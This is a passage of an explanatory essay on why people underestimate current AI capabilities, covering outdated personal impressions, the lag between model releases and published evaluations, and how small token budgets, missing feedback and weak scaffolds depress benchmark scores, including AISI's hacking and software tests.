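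In 2026, by contrast, the AI Futures Project's revisions have all been toward earlier dates. The group is a forecasting organisation known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI counts as an automated coder if the company that owns it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Both had also concluded that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than every five and a half. Under the lag formula, this raises the error in a year-old impression from a factor of 4.5 to between 6 and 8. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

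The largest revision came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

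This was partly an error about the present, because the group had underestimated how much AI was already contributing inside Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a probability of under 4% for so large a speed-up by November, and a forecast over so short a period depends mostly on current conditions. Using public models more often would hardly have helped, because the evidence was inside the company.

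Three revisions in the same direction are only weak evidence of slow updating. A run of surprising news would lead even people who update perfectly to make the same revisions. The milestone also changed between April and November, and the forecasters read each other's work and respond to the same few METR results. Some observers think the latest revisions went too far. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several prominent people who reconsidered their dates after METR's estimate, as well as many sceptics. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but then argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were updating too quickly. The findings concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually dispute the next step, from automated research to AI that is better than top experts at everything, because that step might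 require data from outside AI research.

A larger panel has changed its views much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is "technology of the century" and 9 is "technology of the millennium". Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed. The panel's small shift could be an under-reaction to an eventful nine months or a sensible response to a question about 2040, and one revision is too few to tell which. Experts who assume that AGI comes this century give a median date of 2050, but the institute published no earlier answer to compare it with.

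These records show that people who watch AI closely can err in both directions when they revise their forecasts. The records are little help in understanding a doctor or an official who last tried a chatbot in 2025 and publishes no forecasts. Such a person's impression of AI depends mainly on which system they tried.

### Which system people meet

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, described "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability" in a widely shared post quoted in Axios' *The three realities of AI*. He argued that two groups were talking past each other. Many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it influence their views too much. They laughed at its invented facts and at videos of its voice mode failing at simple questions. A second group paid for the best *agents*, which can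 work on a computer for a long time without help, and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They had watched agents finish programming jobs that would normally take days.

Karpathy's argument also depends on the kind of work, in addition to the age of the model and the price of the subscription. Someone who pays $200 a month but asks mainly for advice, web searches and help with writing will have noticed much less improvement than someone who uses it for technical work. Karpathy gave two reasons. AI companies train models partly by rewarding successful attempts, and success is much easier to judge for a program, which either passes its tests or doesn't, than for an essay. Businesses also pay more for technical work, so the companies assign more people to it. In the lag formula, $d$ is therefore larger for some abilities than for others. A person who uses the newest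 model every day for letters and recipes may have a current view of how well it does those tasks and a very outdated view of how well it programs.

Karpathy's explanation is plausible, but he based it on a look through a social media feed and gave no count of the people in either group. He is also an extreme member of the second group. According to Axios, he told a podcast that he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to AI agents. He acknowledged in the post that heavy technical users are the most prone to "AI psychosis", a joking term for losing one's sense of proportion about the technology. There is also evidence against a wide gap. When Sacher and colleagues surveyed Anthropic's employees and the American public a few months later, the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now.

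The voice mode in those videos can mislead people who use it every day. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that people naturally expect the AI they can talk with to be the smartest one. But when asked how recent its knowledge was, ChatGPT's voice mode answered April 2024, which suggested a model from the time of GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so a person could use voice mode in April 2026 and come away with an impression of AI that was nearly two years out of date. OpenAI may have replaced the model since.

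So $L$ in the lag formula is the time since the person last tried a system plus the time by which that system was already behind the best one available. For someone who last talked to the voice mode in April 2026, $L$ in December is about 31 months, of which eight have passed since they tried it and about 23 are how far the voice mode was already behind.

A weaker setting can have the same effect as an older model. *Reasoning models* work through a problem in writing before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics, programming and other hard questions. OpenAI began to offer them to subscribers in September 2024, but people had to choose them from a menu. In August 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the share of people using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers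 to the $20-a-month Plus plan (Willison, 2025). Willison inferred from these figures that few people had ever used the menu to switch from GPT-4o.

These are shares of users on a given day, so some of the others may have used a reasoning model at other times. With GPT-5, OpenAI's software began to switch reasoning on automatically for some questions, and within days this raised the use of reasoning models more than eleven months of offering them in a menu had. Most of the new users presumably switched because the default had changed, not because they had read about reasoning models. Before that, a typical subscriber was judging AI by a model weaker than one already included in the subscription.

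### OpenAI's figures on how people use its products

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that 14% of the people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly had never used reasoning, 19% had never used data analysis and 12% had never used search. Among daily users the shares were 1%, 3% and 1%. By late 2025, then, the great majority of these workers had tried a reasoning model. But trying one once doesn't keep a person up to date, and usage varied widely. Workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median worker, and 17 times as many about programming.

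Access is not the whole explanation, because subscribers with the same access also use the models very differently. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures use of "thinking capabilities" by the amount of text that the models produce while they reason. Among Plus subscribers, who all pay the same price for the same models, power users used seven times as much as typical users, and almost three times as much per message. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times as much in total as a typical subscriber. OpenAI admits that this is an imperfect proxy, because it compares users with each other and not with the limit of what the models can do.

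Differences between companies have grown since then. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers by how much text the models write for each active user. In June 2026 the top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as much as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. Part of the increase probably comes from agents, which produce far more text on long tasks than a chatbot does. If so, the gap still affects beliefs about AI, because a worker at a typical firm is more likely to know it as a chatbot that answers questions than as an agent that finishes jobs.

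heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI's call for heavier use is also advertising, and adds several other points. The 19% who have never used data analysis may have no data to analyse. A country with little reasoning use on ChatGPT may be using another company's models, which OpenAI can't see. And the figures don't establish that heavier use makes a firm or a country more productive. The timing supports the suspicion of marketing, since Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, presented the report on the same day that OpenAI expanded a programme to sign up governments as partners.

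The company's interest is no reason to doubt the counts, and Altman's figures were unflattering, since they showed that most subscribers had ignored the better product. But the median subscriber may know exactly what a reasoning model can do and have no need for it. The figures show how many people had little contact with the stronger systems and so could have an outdated impression. OpenAI counted messages and text but did not ask users what they thought AI could do, so the figures don't show how many actually do have an outdated impression.

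### Models that nobody outside can try

Even a person who uses the best public model every day is somewhat behind, because AI companies test their strongest models for weeks or months before releasing them, and keep some for selected customers. Outsiders rarely get a figure for the difference, but one emerged during a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The institute asked panellists to predict the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations.

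The panellists had expected about eight months of progress to produce roughly what Anthropic had already built. A time horizon of 3.1 hours is about double one of 1.5 hours, so if time horizons double every four to six months, someone who knew every published result when the survey opened was still four to six months behind. Time horizon measurements are too uncertain to give a precise lag, and a single model doesn't establish a trend.

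## Published studies that test superseded models

People who seldom try AI systems themselves can read published research, but the findings are often older than they look. Suppose a hospital team gives GPT-4o a hundred case histories of rare diseases in September 2024, and it names the right disease in 40. The team analyses the results over the winter, submits a paper in the spring, revises it for the reviewers and publishes it in December 2025. They name GPT-4o in the methods section, but conclude in the abstract that large language models are unreliable at diagnosing rare diseases. A newspaper shortens this to "AI", and in late 2026 an official cites the article in a briefing on what AI can do. Nobody has been dishonest, but the official is relying on test results that are more than two years old.

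*Evaluation lag* is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the lag here is 19 months. The official's information is even older, because people keep citing articles for years.

### Bowman on underclaiming

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gave the first full account of this problem in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text. *Underclaiming* means implying that the best current systems are much less capable than they are. Bowman thought researchers often did it in reaction to hype, which he also considered a real problem.

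One of his examples is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, which showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could fool the best reading-comprehension systems but not people. The strongest system scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the altered one. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69, with about half as many errors on the altered test. Yet later papers cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

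Bowman checked how common such delays were by taking a random sample of ten papers that analysed language models at NAACL 2021, a leading conference. None of them studied a model newer than the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from autumn 2018. The median lag was nearly three years. The sample was small, and a similar count at another conference later that year gave a lag of two years. But using BERT was hard to excuse, since newer models worked with almost the same software. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa scored 96%.

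Bowman also pointed out that researchers tend to repeat successes, but not failures, with each new generation of models, so the record of failures goes out of date while that of successes stays fairly current. Someone who reads widely will see the strengths of the newest models next to the weaknesses of their predecessors, and may decide that the strengths aren't real.

Bowman argued that underclaiming does harm in two ways. First, exaggerating a system's weaknesses to discourage its use can backfire. A company that uses a model to screen job applicants can see whether the model works for its purposes. If researchers say that the model understands nothing, the company has little reason to believe them when they add, correctly, that it is biased. Second, people who don't know what AI can already do will struggle to prepare for what comes next. Bowman offered no evidence that companies stop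 listening to researchers, though the claim is plausible.

### How far behind the tested models are

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the problem across a much larger body of research. They searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and got 112,303 results. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law, programming and education. Two people coded a sample by hand as a check.

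The audit compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A statistical procedure estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

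For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the score of the best model in the study from the score of the best public model on the day of the test:

$$\text{gap} = \text{ECI}_{\text{best public}} - \text{ECI}_{\text{best tested}}$$

Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points. That is nearly the distance from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which ProPakistani reported was leading the index with 161 in June 2026. By Epoch's rough conversion, the best public model could handle tasks about four times as long as the model tested. About 17% of the papers tested the best model then available. The gap grew by about 4 points a year while the frontier rose by about 12.5, so the models researchers used improved about two-thirds as fast as the best available models. In early 2026, the most common main model in new papers was still GPT-4o.

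The figure of 10.45 depends heavily on a guess about when researchers ran their tests. Only 18% of the papers available to the audit in full text give a test date, and for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. Other assumptions give very different medians.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap in index points |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 |
| 90 days | 12.63 |
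| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 270 days | 7.74 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |

Among the 746 papers that state a test date and have a scored model, the median gap is only 3.52 points, which the frontier covers in three or four months. If these papers are typical, most researchers choose a fairly current model, and 180 days is far too short an estimate of the time to publication. Assuming a full year instead would give almost the same gap. But researchers who record the test date may also choose their model more carefully. The mix of fields differs too, since 28% of medical papers give a date and only 5% of programming papers do. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers, as if their dates were unknown, would help to tell these explanations apart. For now, 10.45 points is a poor estimate of how far behind the frontier researchers are when they run their tests.

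The 3.52 figure helps defend researchers' choice of models, but it matters less to readers, who need to know how far behind a model is when they read about it. The row for zero days approximates this gap on the day of publication, and its 14.84 points correspond to about 14 months of progress at the frontier. A team that tests the best model available and then waits a year for publication has chosen well, but its readers still learn about a year-old model.

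Vague model names add more uncertainty. Nearly 1,900 of the scored papers identify their main model only as "ChatGPT", and the audit counts them all as GPT-3.5, an old and weak model. Assuming instead that they all used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time would lower the overall median to 2.21. But that overcorrects. Among the 75 such papers that named the model in their full text and ran their tests after GPT-4o came out, 46 used a model older than GPT-4o. The two human coders also agreed on a paper's main model only 72% of the time. This matters less, because using the oldest model in each paper instead of the newest raises the median only to 14.01.

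The audit found no sign that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. Even so, the delay makes the literature underrate current systems, because AI can still do the tasks that older models could do and may now be able to do the ones they failed at.

### Medical trials and preprints

The best evidence on the delay itself comes from medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and calculated the delay for the 5,775 that named a model in the title or abstract. The mean delay rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

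Some of that increase was automatic. A model that gets no new versions becomes one quarter older every quarter, so the lag grows even if researchers don't change their habits. The researchers estimated that if the mix of models had stayed as it was in 2023, the mean lag would have risen by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It actually rose by 0.329, so the move to newer models offset

$$1 - \frac{0.329}{0.753} \approx 56\%$$

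of the drift. Medical researchers were switching to newer models, but only a little over half as fast as they needed to in order to keep the lag constant.

The most rigorous studies tested some of the oldest models. The median randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI's help, tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for *preprints*, papers that researchers post before peer review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the trials' lag more to the choice of model than to the slowness of trials. They found that 62% of trials tested a discontinued model family, such as GPT-3.5, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, meaning those with new releases in 2024 or later, trials were no further behind than other kinds of study, although they should have been if slowness were the main cause.

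Some teams surely picked old models when better ones were available, but these data don't establish that this mattered more than slow trials. The researchers acknowledge that only 22 trials tested a model family still in development. Their measure also understates the delay in those trials, because it treats a study of GPT-4 as having used the newest GPT-4 release available at publication, even if the team used one from two years earlier. And a trial can end up in the discontinued group just because it was slow. For example, a team that chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was new, and published in 2025 would count as having tested a discontinued model. The researchers say trials take one to two years from design to publication, which could explain most of the 21 months.

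*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) found a similar difference between journals and preprints in 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each study was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In one article published three days after acceptance, the newest model was still about 287 days old. But three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026 also used old models, between 455 and 722 days old. Iacono chose the studies for variety and coded them alone, with help from a language model, so the results can't show what is typical of the field.

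Gringras and Salahshoor's larger sample has the same pattern, with a median gap of 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for papers on the preprint server arXiv. Their 180-day assumption probably exaggerates the difference, since it is likely too long for preprints and too short for journals.

### From one model to "AI"

Readers could allow for a model's age if the abstract named the model, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models in general. The estimate would be 50% using one human coder's labels alone and 59% using the other's. The odds that an abstract made such a general claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Some of these claims may be reasonable, because the count doesn't distinguish a study of ten leading models from a study of one weak model.

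Studies also tend to omit how the model was set up, although this can change its score greatly. Among papers on reasoning models, only 2% of abstracts and 21% of full texts report whether the researchers had turned reasoning on.

Review articles keep old results in circulation longer. In the medical records, reviews named models about 10 months older than those in ordinary empirical studies. Reviews can also combine results from several models as if they came from one. In a journal letter, *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) criticised a review of AI in mental health care for pooling results under the label "GPT-4", arguing that the pooled figure described no system a doctor could use. OpenAI had issued several versions under that name, and their behaviour differed. On one test with prime numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Most of the original studies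 gave no test date, so nobody could separate the results by version afterwards.

Companies eventually withdraw old models, and then nobody can repeat an experiment to check whether a published failure was really due to a badly written prompt. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, looked up the retirement dates of the 50 models that appeared most often in 5,242 biomedical papers. In about 42% of the 8,931 cases where a paper used one of these models, the company had withdrawn the model by publication or was due to withdraw it within two years. A third of the papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it.

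None of these audits examined what readers took from the studies. Gringras and Salahshoor did not trace citations, and nobody asked doctors or officials what they had concluded from an abstract. The audits show that a lot of outdated evidence circulates under general headings, but how much it contributes to observers' underestimation of current capabilities is still a guess.

### When an old result still holds

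A model's age doesn't make a study of it wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the experiments, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with newer models, though some probably would. Iacono cites a programming benchmark on which OpenAI reported 33% for GPT-4o and 75% for GPT-5, though the test conditions also differed. A newer model may do hardly any better on tasks that the older one already did well. Weaknesses can also shrink without disappearing. The 2019 model in Bowman's example still did 20 points worse on the altered passages than on the ordinary ones. A reader who learns of an old model's failure should be unsure whether today's models share it until someone tests them.

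An old model may also be the one that people use. Wolfrath and colleagues found that companies had already withdrawn the tested model at publication in only 2.9% of cases. A hospital that has approved one system, connected it to its records and trained its staff won't replace it every few months, so a study of last year's model can be more useful for questions about care there than a study of this year's. The older study becomes misleading when someone cites it as evidence of what AI can do.

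Other findings go out of date more slowly because they are mainly about people. Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from *claim currency*, which is how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the technology has changed. A ranking of models or a statement that AI can't do some task may be out of date after one release, but a finding about when students trust a chatbot or how a clinic reorganises its work around one may last much longer.

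Testing new models quickly also has drawbacks. Bowman accepted that good analysis takes time, and that researchers often need an older model to reproduce a reported effect. Only 2.5% of the medical papers used a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and medicine would lose a good deal if researchers gave up such studies for quick tests of the newest models.

### Proposed remedies

The easiest remedy is better wording. As a rule of thumb, Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current one, and whether the test was designed to trick models of that kind. The last point matters because some test sets contain only questions that a particular model got wrong, so that model scores zero however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. Iacono recommends naming the model, the month it was tested,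 and its score in the same sentence.

Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, and want journals to reject papers without review if they fail any of three items. These items require a paper to give the exact model version, make claims that fit the class of model it tested, and report whether reasoning was on. They estimate this would take about two sentences in most papers. The checklist is new, and they have no results on whether it changes anything.

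The evidence from older guidelines is mixed. CONSORT-AI, a standard for trials of AI in medicine, has asked for the version of the algorithm since 2020. Even so, only half of the randomised trials in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' collection gave enough detail in the title or abstract to identify the version, compared with 83% of studies that compared several models. Across all designs, the share rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026. Guidelines may have contributed to the increase, but it may also have come from researchers testing more models with a version in the name, such as GPT-4o, and fewer with a bare label like "ChatGPT". Journals may also make a difference. An earlier audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers in leading medical journals found that 51% gave the date of the test, compared with 18% in Gringras and Salahshoor's broader collection. But leading journals may simply attract more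 careful authors.

General advice alone appears to have done little. Broad claims about "AI" became more common in abstracts in the years after Bowman's paper, although he was writing for language researchers and most of the papers in the audit come from other fields.

Better reporting lets readers discount an old result, but updating that result requires a new test. Iacono suggests that authors choose a small set of important or difficult cases in advance and rerun them on a newer model if their main claim is likely to change. Three of the 40 studies clearly reran anything on a successor model. Nobody has yet shown that such a small rerun predicts the result of a full one, which Iacono lists as a question for future research. For trials, Bin Tareaf and colleagues propose treating the model as a replaceable part, so that a team commits to the newest version available at registration and can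 switch versions during the trial. This suits a study of how doctors work with AI better than a study of one product, and switching partway through makes it harder to tell which model produced the result.

New tests also cost money, and Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access to the strongest models. They don't estimate how much this would narrow the gap, because they can't tell from their data why researchers chose the models they did. They plan to repeat the audit in 2028.

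## Tests that give AI systems too little time, budget or help

Researchers can test the newest model and still underestimate it if they stop the test too early. Suppose a security team asks a model to steal a file from a practice network and lets it read and write 2 million *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The model spends 1.5 million tokens mapping the network, finds a way in, and runs out before it gets to the file. It might have finished with 5 million tokens, but the team records a failure, just as it would for a model that never got in.

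### Capability as a curve

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare such a test to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. These researchers, most of them at AISI, replace the single score with a curve. They keep the prompts, tools and number of attempts fixed and let the model work with a very large token budget. For each attempt $i$ they note $\kappa_i$, the number of tokens the model had used when it first got the task right. The score at a budget of $b$ tokens is the share of the $N$ attempts that had succeeded by then:

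$$S(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\kappa_i \le b]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if attempt $i$ succeeded within $b$ tokens and 0 if it didn't. An attempt that succeeds at 3 million tokens still counts as a success at 10 million, so the curve never falls. A score at a small budget is therefore a lower bound on the score at a larger one. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the model can do better than its score by an unknown amount.

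A curve that levels off is better evidence of a limit, but only for that setup. A cap on the number of steps can flatten the curve, and so can software that loses track of the model's earlier work. The curve may also exaggerate the difference between small and large budgets, because testers usually derive the whole curve from long attempts by calculating what the score would have been if they had stopped sooner. A model told that it had only 1 million tokens might have worked faster.

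A fixed budget affects long tasks most. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks, found the cheapest successful attempt by any model at each, and compared its cost with the time a skilled person needs. The number of tokens rose roughly as a power of human time. If $h$ is the human time, the cost is about $c\,h^{a}$ tokens, with $a$ between 0.7 and 1.0 and $c$ a constant. A budget of $B$ tokens then rules out every task longer than

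$$h_{\max} = \left(\frac{B}{c}\right)^{1/a}$$

Short tasks get a full attempt, but tasks longer than $h_{\max}$ fail however good the model is. This especially affects time horizons, which depend on how models do at long tasks. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has checked the trend only for software and hacking.

### The AI Security Institute's experiments

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to pay for large token budgets. Most models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so extra tokens did little to help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this had changed with models released around November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual and found that recent ones made good use of 10 to 50 times the typical amount. About 8% of AISI's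 tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

McFadyen and colleagues then tried large budgets in other fields. They tested three successive Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro contain software tasks, and FrontierMath contains advanced mathematics problems. In HealthBench, models reply to medical questions, and a grader marks the replies against criteria written by doctors. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many academic subjects. The researchers also reused results from two hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

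Every model in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold and made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on its answers and five without. A model could keep working after submitting an answer and submit again, up to 999 times, but the software ended the attempt if the model kept giving the same answer. When the record of its work grew too long, the model wrote a summary and continued from that. The table compares scores at the experiment's budgets with scores at the budgets typical of published tests.

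| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the experiment | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The average gain of 11.7 points on FrontierMath is less certain than it looks. The researchers used only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to between one and two more problems solved.

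The gains on software in the table look tiny because the table starts at the top of the usual range, where testers already allow 7 or 16 million tokens. At the bottom of the range, testers allow only about 0.9 million tokens on TerminalBench and 0.5 million on SWE-Bench Pro, and tests that stop there miss a good deal of what a system can do. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. Readers often can't tell whether a test used a low or high limit, since more than two-thirds of the published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked don't give one.

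METR's results also suggest that increasing an already large budget does little to improve performance on software tests. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, a METR note from February 2026, reports that raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon on METR's software tasks.

Hacking tests showed the largest effects. In a *capture-the-flag* task, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI has 71 of these tasks, and all ten models tested on them were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI also has a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into and search. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

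From the capture-the-flag results, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. That sevenfold difference is 2.8 doublings, and AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon on these tasks doubles every 4.7 months. Someone who knew only the newest model's small-budget result would therefore be about as wrong as someone whose information was 13 months old. The token budget was probably not the only limit, however. Under AISI's power law, a budget 20 times larger should allow tasks at least 20 times longer, but the horizon grew only sevenfold.

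The small budget also made progress look slower. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra budget. If the 4.7-month doubling time shortened in proportion, it would be about three months, though AISI calculated the 4.7-month figure over a longer period. A forecaster who relied on small-budget tests would therefore underestimate both what the newest model can do and how fast models are improving.

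McFadyen and colleagues looked at where newer models' gains came from. These models solved tasks that earlier ones couldn't, and on five of the six benchmarks they succeeded more consistently at tasks within their reach. They used fewer tokens on only four of the six. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

HealthBench is the clearest exception. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. A model attacking a network can see whether the attack succeeded, but a model answering HealthBench's medical questions has no tools and nothing to check its answers against. The grader, a small 2024 model called GPT-4o mini, may also fail to recognise improvements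 in answers that are already good. McFadyen and colleagues mention both this and a real limit to the models' medical knowledge, but their data can't separate the two.

A single attempt is affordable even with a large budget. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,500 per model, which adds up for a team that tests many models. AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, cost per success usually falls at first because more attempts can finish, then rises because more of the money goes to hopeless attempts. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants the work done. But the success rate may still be rising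 at that budget, so a test that stops there gives only a lower bound on capability.

### Telling a model that its answer was right

In half of the attempts in the main experiment, the software told the model after each submission whether the answer was correct or, for HealthBench, how many points it had earned, which an ordinary exam would not reveal. In the other half, the software confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

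Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting AI systems submit again raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. McFadyen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of feedback on the other three benchmarks.

Whether this is a fair test depends on what a real user would know. A hacker can usually tell whether a password works, a programmer can run a program, and a mathematician can check a formal proof by computer. When users could get this kind of feedback, leaving it out of the test would make the model look weaker than it is.

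An exam question with an unknown answer is different, because only someone who already has the answer can say whether a guess is right. A model that had hundreds of guesses, and was reliably told whether each was right, could find some short answers by elimination. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason, but a model can also guess an answer that is a small whole number this way. Recognising the right answer may be the hardest part of such a question, so the result without feedback is the better measure of what the model knows.

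Even that result is somewhat generous, because a task counts as solved if any of the model's submissions is correct, including one that the model later abandons. When the researchers counted only the first submission or only the last, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro. The broad pattern of gains from larger budgets was the same under all three ways of counting. Still, a person who reads only one final answer should expect a lower success rate than the curves show, unless something can pick out the best attempt. In a small pilot, a language model did this fairly well on some of the benchmarks.

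### Prompts, tools, scaffolds and further training

A generous budget doesn't help a model that lacks the right tools or instructions. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to get more out of a finished model. Testers can write prompts that encourage it to break a task into parts, or give it a command line or internet access. They can have it produce several answers and keep the best, put it in a scaffold that lets it revise its work, or set up several copies to criticise each other. AISI warns that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another, so a tester who uses last year's prompts on this year's model may get a misleadingly low score.

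Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare the value of such methods. They reviewed published results for five kinds: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating data for further training. Because researchers had tested the methods on different tasks, the review converted each improvement into *training compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Let $P(C)$ be the score of a model trained with compute $C$, and suppose some method raises that score to $P^{*}$. The *compute-equivalent gain* is

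$$\frac{C^{*}}{C}, \quad \text{where } P(C^{*}) = P^{*}$$

This figure is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. It was more than 5 for most of the methods and more than 20 for some. Further training to make use of a method typically cost less than 1% of the cost of the original training. So in 2023, someone who tested a model without these methods could easily underestimate it by as much as if it had been trained with a fifth of the compute.

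These estimates come from a review, not from new experiments. A method that gives a factor of 20 on one kind of task may not help with another, and two methods that each give a factor of 5 do not necessarily give a factor of 25 together. AI companies have since built many of these methods into their models and products, so adding them would probably help less today.

METR (2024) compared how much OpenAI's further training improved GPT-4 with how much outsiders could add. METR ran successive versions of the model on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as setting up a small website and fixing a faulty server. In a simple scaffold, the original model completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, completed 30%. METR then added better tools and had the model propose eight actions at every step, from which another model, trained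 on almost 9,000 human ratings, chose one. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

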